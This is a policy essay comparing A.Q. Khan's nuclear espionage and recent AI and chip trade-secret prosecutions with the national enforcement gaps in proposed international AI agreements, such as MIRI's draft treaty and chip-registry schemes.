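FDO was an engineering laboratory in Amsterdam owned by the industrial group VMF-Stork. It helped develop centrifuges for the Dutch part of Urenco, the British, German and Dutch enrichment company. Khan joined FDO in 1972, after studying in Delft and Leuven. There he learned about secret processes at Urenco's plant in Almelo, according to a declassified document published by the National Security Archive. Ray Whitney, a British Conservative MP, later pointed out that Khan had never worked for Urenco itself (Hansard, 1979). That was part of the problem, because the secrets belonged to Urenco and three governments, but a subcontractor decided what Khan worked on from day to day.

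By most accounts, FDO also used Khan's language skills. In late 1974 he spent 16 days at Almelo helping to translate German reports on a newer centrifuge into Dutch. An engineer with that access could learn who made the parts as well as what they looked like, and Khan later bought from several of Urenco's suppliers.

The Dutch government played down how much Khan had seen. A working group of officials investigated in 1979, and parliament received a heavily censored version of its report the next year. According to Kernenergie in Nederland's *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport*, the public version said the group could not prove that Khan had deliberately taken or passed on secrets, although Pakistan had plausibly obtained them through him. According to Stop Wapenhandel, a secret report of July 1979 had already noted that Khan had access to the 4-M, a centrifuge then still under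 development. Parliament learned this only when a radio programme obtained the report in 2005. Experts have since seen features of the 4-M in the older centrifuge that Khan's network sold to Iran and Libya.

The Dutch were also slow to inform their partners. In January 1980 the Labour MP Tam Dalyell asked Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, why the Netherlands had said nothing about the security breaches for four years. Thatcher replied that the confidential Dutch report examined how far Dutch officials had understood what Khan was doing (Hansard, 1980).

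### What Frits Veerman reported

Frits Veerman, a technical photographer at FDO, suspected Khan earlier than most. In mid-1975, by his account, Khan asked him to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home. That year Veerman twice phoned the parent company anonymously and told a director's secretary that he suspected a foreign colleague. The Dutch Ministry of the Interior's *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021), which reconstructs the affair from the surviving files, could not establish whether he named Khan.

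Khan went to Pakistan on holiday in December 1975 and never came back. In 1976 Veerman raised his concerns about Khan with his manager during a car journey. He was surprised that a foreign colleague could see information for which he himself had needed a security check, but he spoke only in general terms because the manager got on well with Khan. He did not make a detailed report until September, when he met the parent company's directors and an officer of the BVD, the domestic security service.

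Veerman later told the police that he had warned his superiors while Khan was still at FDO, but the government inquiry and the Dutch Whistleblowers Authority both date his report to September 1976, after Khan had left. The discrepancy may come from his anonymous calls in 1975, a warning that the company could easily ignore.

In mid-1977 Khan wrote to ask Veerman for photographs of items covered by state secrecy. Veerman showed the letter to FDO's management. He told the BVD that one of his superiors had repeatedly asked for the letter, saying it would be dangerous for FDO if the police got it and better to burn it. Veerman refused to hand it over. In October FDO applied for permission to dismiss him, citing a lack of work, and he lost his job on 1 July 1978. A year later he gave the BVD his original letters from Khan and a tape of a telephone call.

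The National Ombudsman found in 1986 that Veerman's dismissal was not directly connected with what he had told the BVD. In 2020 the Whistleblowers Authority found it plausible that it was connected with his reports, and recognised him as a whistleblower. The two findings are compatible, because a company can punish an employee for warning his bosses without any prompting from the security service.

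Veerman also accused the state of intimidating him through about 30 interviews, house searches and pressure from an investigating judge. The Dutch Ministry of the Interior found records of three BVD interviews and one with the police, and no sign of intimidation. This is weak evidence against his claim after more than 40 years, particularly since the criminal file on Khan has disappeared. In *Integriteitsbeleid openbaar bestuur en politie* (2022), a letter to parliament, the minister expressed deep regret that Veerman, who had died the year before, had waited so long for recognition, but refused compensation.

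Veerman's experience suggests that Daniel Geiges, the engineer on the Libyan plant in South Africa, had good reason to fear for his job if he spoke up.

### The conviction of 1983 and the CIA's alleged request

Dutch justice authorities announced a criminal inquiry in February 1981, more than five years after Khan left. According to Kernenergie in Nederland, they issued no arrest warrant because they saw no possibility of extradition. They also opened preliminary inquiries into FDO and another company.

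On 14 November 1983 a court in Amsterdam convicted Khan in his absence of trying to obtain secret information and sentenced him to four years in prison. The case rested on letters he had sent from Pakistan to former colleagues. It was much harder to prove what he had taken out of the country in 1975, since nobody had searched him and he may have carried much of it in his memory. In 1985 an appeal court quashed the conviction because the authorities had not properly served him with the summons. This did not clear him of writing the letters, but prosecutors did not try him again. He returned to the Netherlands in 1992 against the government's wishes, according to the Argos radio investigation *Rol Nederland bij ontwikkeling atoombom Midden-Oosten*.

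The best-known explanation for this leniency comes from Ruud Lubbers, who was economics minister in 1975 and prime minister from 1982 to 1994. In 2005 he told Dutch radio that the CIA had asked the Netherlands in 1975, and again in 1986, to leave Khan alone so that the agency could follow him and learn more. The common account that American officials protected Khan in the 1970s depends heavily on this statement.

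Lubbers's claim is credible but uncorroborated. He held offices in which he could have learned of such a request, and he had no obvious reason to invent a story that embarrassed his own governments. But he was speaking 30 years later, and no published document confirms what he said. In *How the Netherlands made it possible to create the Islamic nuclear bomb* (2016), published by the Dutch party SP, a party member was still asking the intelligence oversight body to find out what influence the CIA had.

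Most of what happened also makes sense without a request from the CIA. FDO did not act on vague warnings, the security service heard a detailed one nine months too late, and by 1981 prosecutors could not get Khan back. A CIA request would mainly help explain why the Dutch did not arrest him in the last months of 1975, when they still could have.

### Skill that drawings leave out

In the late 1980s Khan and his colleagues published journal articles on assembling centrifuges, with information that Western governments treated as classified. Albright and Hinderstein think these articles may have served as advertising. Khan's customers kept paying for samples, training and advice, which suggests that written information was not enough to build a working machine.

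They lacked tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire by doing a job and cannot fully put into words. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. Although the published descriptions were available to everyone, he found that no laboratory succeeded without personal contact with one that already had a working laser. Scientists who had built the laser often did not know which of their habits mattered. A centrifuge tolerates far less error than a laser because it spins close to the limit of what its materials can stand.

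For this reason the network could replace a workshop more easily than a person. It offered Libya both equipment and continuing technical help to get the plant running. In South Africa, Johan Meyer could not work from the Pakistani drawings until Geiges corrected them. In Malaysia, Urs Tinner set up the machines and took the drawings away as each part was finished, so the factory's workers could make parts without learning what they were for.

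Pakistan had also benefited from lectures, which customs officers could not have intercepted. According to Albright and Hinderstein, the weapon documents that Libya received include dated, handwritten notes from lectures by named Chinese weapons experts, apparently taken by people who worked for Khan.

Tacit knowledge spreads slowly, usually between people who work side by side for weeks or months. Their travel and salaries leave records, which gives governments some chance of detecting the transfer. But governments cannot take away skills people already have, and nearly all the network's experts had learned theirs in lawful jobs.

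AI developers publish far more of their methods than centrifuge makers did, but they still keep a lot to themselves, such as how they prepare training data and what they do when an expensive training run starts to fail. In June 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Such hiring is lawful, and the offers suggest how much experience can be worth even when the new employee brings no files.

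### Licences for access to technology

Under American export rules, giving a foreigner controlled technology inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. Lawyers call this a deemed export. If the technology would need a licence for the country where the person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident, the employer needs a licence before showing the person a controlled design, explaining it or handing over controlled source code.

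The rule does not apply to permanent residents of the United States or to refugees. It also excludes published information, ordinary university courses and basic research that scientists intend to publish. The licence covers access to controlled technology, so a company may hire a Chinese engineer without one if her work involves no such technology.

A deemed-export rule can interrupt the work of people under no suspicion, as the June 2026 order to Anthropic did for the company's foreign employees, and the employer may be the first to suffer.

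The European Union controls files sent out of the Union and some technical assistance to weapons programmes, but it has no general deemed-export rule. Britain requires many foreign students and researchers in sensitive subjects to obtain clearance before they apply for a visa.

A deemed-export rule would have covered Khan, a Pakistani citizen working at the Dutch firm FDO, but it probably would not have stopped him. The centrifuge reports were already secret, and Veerman had needed a security check to work with such information. FDO could have ignored a licence condition as easily as it ignored the existing restrictions.

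### Theft, job changes and work abroad

American law has two criminal offences for stolen business secrets. For theft of trade secrets, prosecutors must show that the owner protected the information, that it was valuable because it was secret, and that the defendant took it to benefit someone other than the owner, knowing that this would harm the owner. For economic espionage, they must show that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agents. The difference matters in practice because many people who take files to China want to start a company or get a better job there.

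The same body of law protects people who simply leave. A 2016 federal statute bars courts from blocking a new job merely because of what a person knows, and California voids most agreements that forbid employees to join a competitor. An AI researcher in San Francisco can therefore leave one laboratory on Friday and start at its rival on Monday, as long as they don't take the old laboratory's confidential files or specific secrets with them. The boundary is blurred for anything the researcher remembers, because most people cannot separate a general lesson about training models from the confidential experiment in which they learned it.

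Some governments restrict work for particular employers even when nobody has stolen anything. Since October 2022, American citizens and permanent residents have needed a licence to support the production of advanced chips at certain factories in China. In Taiwan, people who work on core technologies with substantial government funding need permission to visit mainland China. These rules can limit the spread of tacit knowledge, which trade-secret law mostly cannot, but they do so by restricting the careers of innocent people.

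### Linwei Ding and the Chinese government

Linwei Ding, a software engineer, joined Google in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to a personal account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The documents described Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer. Meanwhile, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and then began to found his own company in Shanghai. He promised investors an AI supercomputer adapted from Google's designs. He moved the files to his own computer in December 2023 and left Google within two weeks.

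Talking to a start-up or founding one may have broken Google's rules, but neither is theft, and Ding's lawyer built the defence on this distinction. "You can be a bad employee," she told the jury in San Francisco, adding that this was no crime (Bloomberg Government, *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*, 2026). Another lawyer argued that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents (Bloomberg Government, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*, 2026). Even if that was true, taking secrets with the required intent is enough for a conviction. In January 2026 the jury found him guilty on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft.

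On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts against Ding and upheld the others, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. Ding had applied for a government talent programme and hoped for state customers, but the judge found no indication that he meant to give secrets to anyone in the government. At most, he had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

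Ding could have received up to ten years on each remaining count. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one year minus a day and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). Another engineer in California, Chenguang Gong, received 46 months after pleading guilty to one count of the same offence, the US Department of Justice announced. He had transferred more than 3,600 files, and the secrets in his case included sensors for detecting missile launches, which may explain much of the difference between the two sentences.

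The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on his company, the start-up programme that had funded it and three related firms, as ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reported. The sanctions did not require a jury verdict. China's commerce ministry objected and said the country's achievements in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

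### Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan's courts have been much harsher, in a case that did not involve China. Chen Li-ming left the chipmaker TSMC for a Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that sells TSMC equipment. The move was lawful, but from 2023 he repeatedly asked former colleagues for confidential information on TSMC's most advanced manufacturing process, to help his new employer win orders. They opened documents on their work laptops and he photographed the screens, according to *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社. Another engineer, Chen Wei-chieh, logged in with a colleague's password without the colleague's knowledge.

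In April 2026 a court sentenced Chen Li-ming to ten years in prison and three TSMC engineers to between two and six years. It also fined the subsidiary 150 million Taiwan dollars, about $4.8 million, for failing to supervise Chen. The court may suspend the fine if the company pays the same total to TSMC and the treasury. Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026) calls the case the first against a company under the core-technology provisions of the National Security Act. Taiwan's Supreme Court rejected the two remaining appeals on 30 July, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026).

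Lai and Chan (2026) reported in *Taiwan court sentences ex-Tokyo Electron staff to 10 years* that the judge believed Chen Li-ming had mainly wanted to improve his performance at work. That motive is less threatening than Ding's plan to build a supercomputer in China, yet Chen's sentence was ten times as long as Ding's. Taiwanese prosecutors can charge people with using government-designated core technologies abroad without proving that a foreign government was meant to benefit. This makes convictions easier, but lets the state punish a sales engineer almost as severely as a spy.

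| Defendants | Recipient | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, Google | His own start-up in China, according to prosecutors | One year minus a day, both sides appealing |
| Chen Li-ming and three TSMC engineers | Tokyo Electron's subsidiary in Taiwan | 10, 6, 3 and 2 years, final |
| Four other former TSMC employees | China, allegedly | Indicted in July |
| Former employee of SK Hynix, South Korea | Chinese companies | 18 months, upheld on appeal |

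Taiwan's July indictment of former TSMC employees is its first over core technology allegedly meant for China, according to *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC employees in first China-linked national core tech espionage case* (Chen, 2026). Prosecutors accuse a former deputy manager of copying 21 confidential documents. *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China* (James, 2026) reports that prosecutors came across the case while investigating an alleged spy network linked to the Chinese military.

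*Ex-SK Hynix employee gets 18 months for leaking chip secrets* (Wang, 2026) reports that the South Korean defendant leaked secrets about image sensors while looking for a new job, including at Huawei's chip unit. Applying to a Chinese company and describing one's experience is legal, but he used his employer's secrets in his application.

### The price of controlling people

Nationality is the easiest basis for restricting people's access to technical knowledge, but courts have not always accepted it. In 2006 the UN Security Council called on states to prevent specialised teaching that could help Iran's nuclear programme. The Netherlands, which had once let Khan read secret reports, responded by barring Iranian citizens from certain nuclear courses and sites unless they obtained an exemption. The Dutch Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that this was unlawful discrimination, because the government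 had not justified singling out all Iranians.

The United States had similar trouble with the China Initiative, which the Justice Department began in 2018 to combat economic espionage. Several cases against academics were about undisclosed Chinese funding rather than stolen secrets, and some collapsed. The department ended the programme in 2022, acknowledging that many people saw it as biased.

Even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms when few people are guilty. Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 foreign engineers intend to steal secrets, and that a screening method identifies 8 of them but wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others. The roughly 200 innocent engineers it flags will make up about 96 per cent of those under suspicion. The numbers are invented, but any screening of a large and mostly honest workforce has this problem.

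A nationality rule also misses many offenders. Gong held both American and Chinese citizenship, so deemed-export licensing would not have applied to him. Gotthard Lerch and the Tinners were Europeans who had learned their trade in European industry.

Countries can also lose the people they distrust. The United States revoked the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, in 1950 on suspicion of communism. The authorities kept him from leaving for five years, then let him go to China, where he led the development of its missiles. AI depends even more on foreigners than rocketry did. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that 38 per cent of leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had done their first degree in China, slightly more than in the United States. A policy that drove many of these researchers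 away would give China more tacit knowledge than Ding's 2,000 pages contained.

Restricting access to particular documents is fairer, because it affects only the people who work with them, regardless of nationality, and leaves employees free to change jobs. But it depends on employers noticing misuse, and they can be slow. The leak to Chen Li-ming began almost two years before TSMC reported it. Whenever Chen Wei-chieh used his colleague's password, a log of who had opened the files would have shown the wrong person. Veerman suspected Khan within months of being asked to photograph the drawings. Companies that want employees to report such suspicions have to make it safe to do so, which FDO did not.

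## What proposed AI agreements ask of national enforcement

Researchers have proposed several international agreements to limit AI development. As under the NPT, national governments would still be responsible for arrests and trials. The proposals go into far more detail on counting chips and inspecting data centres than on what should happen to a company that breaks the rules.

### A draft treaty, a chip agreement and a pause button

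*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty of 15 articles with commentary. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects catastrophe if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Members would ban training any model with more than 10^24 calculations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53, and would move large groups of AI chips into declared and monitored data centres. A new technical body would do the daily work under an Executive Council, which would at first consist of the United States and China and would decide by consensus.

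MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the text as one example of such an agreement. In a later conference paper with the same title, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) write that the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but that the political will to do so does not exist.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes AI institutions that borrow from nuclear ones. An International AI Agency would set safety standards and check compliance. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, exporting countries would refuse to supply large quantities of the best AI chips to any state that had not met those standards.

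*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button". Manufacturers would register every advanced chip, later owners would record each transfer, and some chips would eventually enforce limits on their own use.

### What national law would have to contain

Under Article I of the MIRI draft, each member "prohibits and prevents" the development of superintelligence within its jurisdiction. This is stricter than the NPT's export rule, because a government could be in breach even if its police had tried hard to prevent that development and failed.

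Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Members would update a register of these chips every 90 days, with serial numbers where available. They would give 14 days' notice of any transfer, and the technical body would have to approve it. It would normally approve chip sales between members and refuse sales to outsiders. Most countries would need new licensing laws to comply, because a government can give notice of a sale only if the reseller reports it.

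Only Article IX requires members to impose penalties, and it covers restricted research, such as work on making general AI systems much more capable or much cheaper to train. Each member must pass the laws needed to punish such research severely enough to deter it. A footnote suggests exploring whether a researcher who deliberately seeks to build superintelligence could be guilty of a crime against humanity. No article expressly requires a penalty for selling chips without approval or hiding a data centre.

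A government that took the treaty seriously would probably create those offences anyway, but membership doesn't guarantee it. Malaysia had belonged to the NPT for almost 34 years when its police found no export offence to charge SCOPE with. Governments could similarly misread the draft's rule on sales as covering only their own chips, because it begins "No Party sells or transfers AI chips" and a Party is a state. Most chips belong to companies. The ban on large training runs is better worded because it also requires members not to permit "any entity" in their jurisdiction to conduct one.

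MIRI's draft agreement takes much of its inspection and dispute procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it has no equivalent of the convention's Article VII, which would have been a better model for national enforcement. Article VII requires members to enact criminal laws against private offenders, apply them to their own citizens abroad and give one another legal assistance. Resolution 1540 is another possible model, though a weaker one because it leaves the choice of penalties to each government.

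Belfield relies mainly on the threat of withholding chips. A company that refused regulation could not accumulate enough chips for a large training run, and developers or data centres that broke the rules might face unspecified sanctions. Chip makers and resellers would report transfers to a registry. If a chip went missing, the last recorded holder would be responsible. This rule would show investigators where to start, but it would be harsh on a firm deceived by a customer if it were used as a basis for criminal punishment.

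Al Ramiah and colleagues say the most about cloud firms. Providers would verify the identity of large customers, ask what they planned to train, log their use and report suspicious requests. Penalties would range from fines to criminal prosecution. They cite as a precedent the $1.3 billion fine that the US Treasury imposed on TD Bank in 2024 for failing to check its customers properly. Customs officers would also compare shipments with the chip registry and seize undeclared hardware.

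In the table, "Gap" marks a place where a failure from the Khan cases could recur.

| | Draft treaty (MIRI) | Chip agreement (Belfield) | Pause button (Al Ramiah and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal offences | Restricted research. Gap: chip sales and hidden data centres | Gap: no offences defined | Prosecution possible. Gap: offences not defined |
| Licensing | Approval of chip transfers, declared data centres | Chip exports only to compliant states, possible approval of training runs | Licences for chip exports and production |
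| Duties on resellers | Gap: none directly, since states answer for sales | Report transfers, answer for missing chips | Record owners, transfers and declared use |
| Duties on cloud firms | Accept monitoring of chip use | Report large data centres and large foreign customers' jobs | Identify customers, log use, report suspicions |
| Penalties | Enough to deter, for research only | Loss of chip supply, unspecified sanctions | Fines, loss of licences or access, prosecution |
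| Extradition | Gap | Gap | Gap |
| Evidence for foreign prosecutors | Gap: information goes to the coalition | Gap: information goes to regulators | Gap: information goes to regulators |
| Help for weaker states | Gap | Skills and computing resources. Gap: police and customs | Possible money or technical support for verification |
| A state whose firm breaks the rules without its approval | Extra monitoring, loss of hardware, sanctions, force as a last resort. Gap: no separate rule for unapproved breaches | Loss of chip imports until it complies | Trade restrictions, mostly on firms |

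The proposals by Belfield and by Al Ramiah and colleagues are outlines, so it is not surprising that they leave out extradition. MIRI's treaty text leaves it out too, which is more serious because that text is detailed enough to specify how many hours a government has to answer a complaint. MIRI leaves many details to later annexes, but those it lists are mostly technical.

The MIRI draft would protect informants better than the nuclear treaties do. Members would have to protect employees, contractors and suppliers from dismissal and prosecution if they report violations, cancel any confidentiality clause that prevented them from reporting, and offer asylum to those in danger. Frits Veerman, who lost his job at FDO after reporting Khan, had no such protection.

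### A reseller and an undeclared data centre

Suppose the MIRI draft is in force and a reseller in member state A secretly sells 125 servers, with 1,000 H100 chips in total, to a company in member state B. The buyer installs them in an undeclared data centre. The deal is worth about $28 million at the price per server in Tommy Shad English's order.

A's authorities have the first chance to notice. The reseller's stock far exceeds 16 chips, so it should be in a declared facility, where inspectors or cameras might detect the servers leaving. The reseller could avoid this by never declaring the stock, or by filling the racks with dummies, as the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly did. The next update of the register might be 90 days away. By MIRI's estimate, 1,000 H100s could reach the banned 10^24 calculations in less than 12 days, so the buyer could complete seven such runs before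 the update.

The reseller could also split the order among 63 front companies, each receiving no more than 16 chips. Groups that small may remain outside declared facilities. Article V requires notice of "any" planned transfer, but a defence lawyer would cite the commentary, according to which the draft does not require formal registration of every small sale and members need only make reasonable efforts to monitor such sales.

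If A misses the sale, other members may still find the data centre. For a site with 1,000 chips, the draft's appendix rates satellite images as only somewhat useful to international inspectors and electricity monitoring as having no value. It rates manufacturers' sales records, black-market monitoring and whistleblowers much higher. The evidence is therefore most likely to come from a discrepancy in a company's accounts or from a technician in B who reports the site.

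Any member could then request a challenge inspection. If the United States and China both agreed, B would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours. B would also have to halt and report any banned training run it discovered. The technical body has no police, so B's own officers would have to seize the servers under B's own law.

A is the natural place to prosecute the reseller, but the charge would depend on which country A was:

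- In the United States, prosecutors could use export law.
- In Singapore, they could charge fraud if the reseller had lied to the supplier.
- In Malaysia, they could try the Strategic Trade Act, but might have to prove a link to weapons of mass destruction.
- In a country with no relevant law, they could charge nothing, although the sale had violated the treaty.

Prosecutors might also be able to use the research rules. Article VIII forbids members to assist prohibited research, including by providing chips. If A had extended this ban to companies, prosecutors could charge the reseller with assisting the buyer. They would have to prove that the buyer was doing prohibited research and, in most legal systems, that the reseller knew this. The charge might not apply if the buyer was training a very large model by familiar methods, which breaks the limit on calculations but is not necessarily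 research.

Under Article II of the draft, members would presume that any unauthorised development beyond the limits was aimed at superintelligence. This would shorten arguments between governments, but a criminal court should not convict a reseller based on an assumption about a customer.

B would prosecute the data centre's operator if B had made it an offence not to declare a data centre. If the reseller had fled to B, A would need an extradition treaty with B, and the reseller's conduct would usually have to be an offence in both countries.

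A's prosecutors would also want the buyer's contracts and testimony from its staff. The technical body might hold some of this information. It must pass everything it has to the American and Chinese governments, but it has no duty to give anything to a prosecutor in A. The commentary suggests copying the intelligence services' "third party rule", which forbids a recipient to pass information on without the source's consent. This rule encourages services to share information, but it could leave A's prosecutors with as little help as Gotthard Lerch's prosecutors got from the governments that had uncovered the Libyan order.

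Meanwhile, B could complain about A, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. The Executive Council could order extra monitoring, take away some of A's AI hardware or call for sanctions. The Council might be lenient if A had prosecuted the reseller, but the draft does not guarantee leniency, so a government that discovered such a sale might be tempted to keep quiet. Because the Council decides by consensus, the United States and China could each block a finding against themselves or a friendly country.

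If B were outside the agreement, it would have no duty to admit inspectors, seize the servers or help A's prosecutors. Members could impose sanctions and visa bans and, as a last resort, sabotage the data centre or take military action against it. It would be strange for a treaty to permit an air strike on the buyer without requiring members to criminalise the seller's conduct.

Under the Secure Chips Agreement, A would risk losing its supply of chips, so it would have a strong reason to watch its resellers. But the exporting countries would have to be willing to cut off a valuable customer or ally. They would also have to judge A's enforcement as well as its laws, since South Africa's laws had looked sound too.

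### Whether technology can replace the police

Al Ramiah and colleagues want to make dangerous AI development "logistically and technically infeasible" as well as illegal. If chips enforced the rules themselves, it would matter less whether a country had a good prosecutor.

One proposed design works like a software subscription. Each chip needs a digital licence that an authority renews periodically, and the chip slows down or stops if the licence is not renewed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a version in which the chip falls to 1 per cent of its normal performance. Suppose a licence lasts a month and a chip is useful for three years. A buyer who cannot renew gets one thirty-sixth of the chip's working life, so a chip that normally costs $28,000 is worth less than $800 to him.

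Smuggling would then lose most of its profit even if no seller were caught or convicted, since an expiring licence costs the buyer money. This is a serious argument, because courts have rarely taken enough from suppliers to make the trade unprofitable.

The hardware to enforce such a treaty is not ready. Ansari rates 20 mechanisms and finds that the ones most needed are the least developed. Physical inspections and export controls already exist, and software that checks a chip's location could follow soon. Secure counters of a chip's total use and built-in off-switches still need research. Ansari cites an estimate that such on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach wide enough use. If work began now, they would reach that point between 2032 and the end of 2034. Older chips would lack the new controls, but most of them would be obsolete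 by then.

Whoever controls the licences could switch off data centres in other countries. Many governments would refuse to give a foreign authority that power, and Ansari considers this political objection the main obstacle to remote disabling. Several states could share the authority, but then any of them might protect an ally by refusing to act. Al Ramiah and colleagues also warn that an offender could evade the controls by forging licences or dividing a large training run into many small ones that each stay under the limit.

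Even good governance hardware would depend on police and courts. Ansari argues that such hardware should aim to reveal tampering, as IAEA seals do, because no chip can resist every attack by a determined state. Once a seal is broken, officers have to enter the building and a court has to deal with the owner. Al Ramiah and colleagues also call tracking without legal force inadequate. Even perfect tracking would not have given the Malaysian police an offence to charge.

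A seller whose customers' chips stop working may also keep the money and start again under another company name. Ansari notes that cloud customers turned away by one provider can move to a country with looser rules. The chips they rent there may be exactly where the registry lists them.

Better detection would probably increase the demand for investigators, at least at first. Grunewald and Fist's median estimate is that smugglers sent 140,000 chips to China in 2024. If a registry had exposed only a tenth of them, investigators would have had 14,000 chips to trace.
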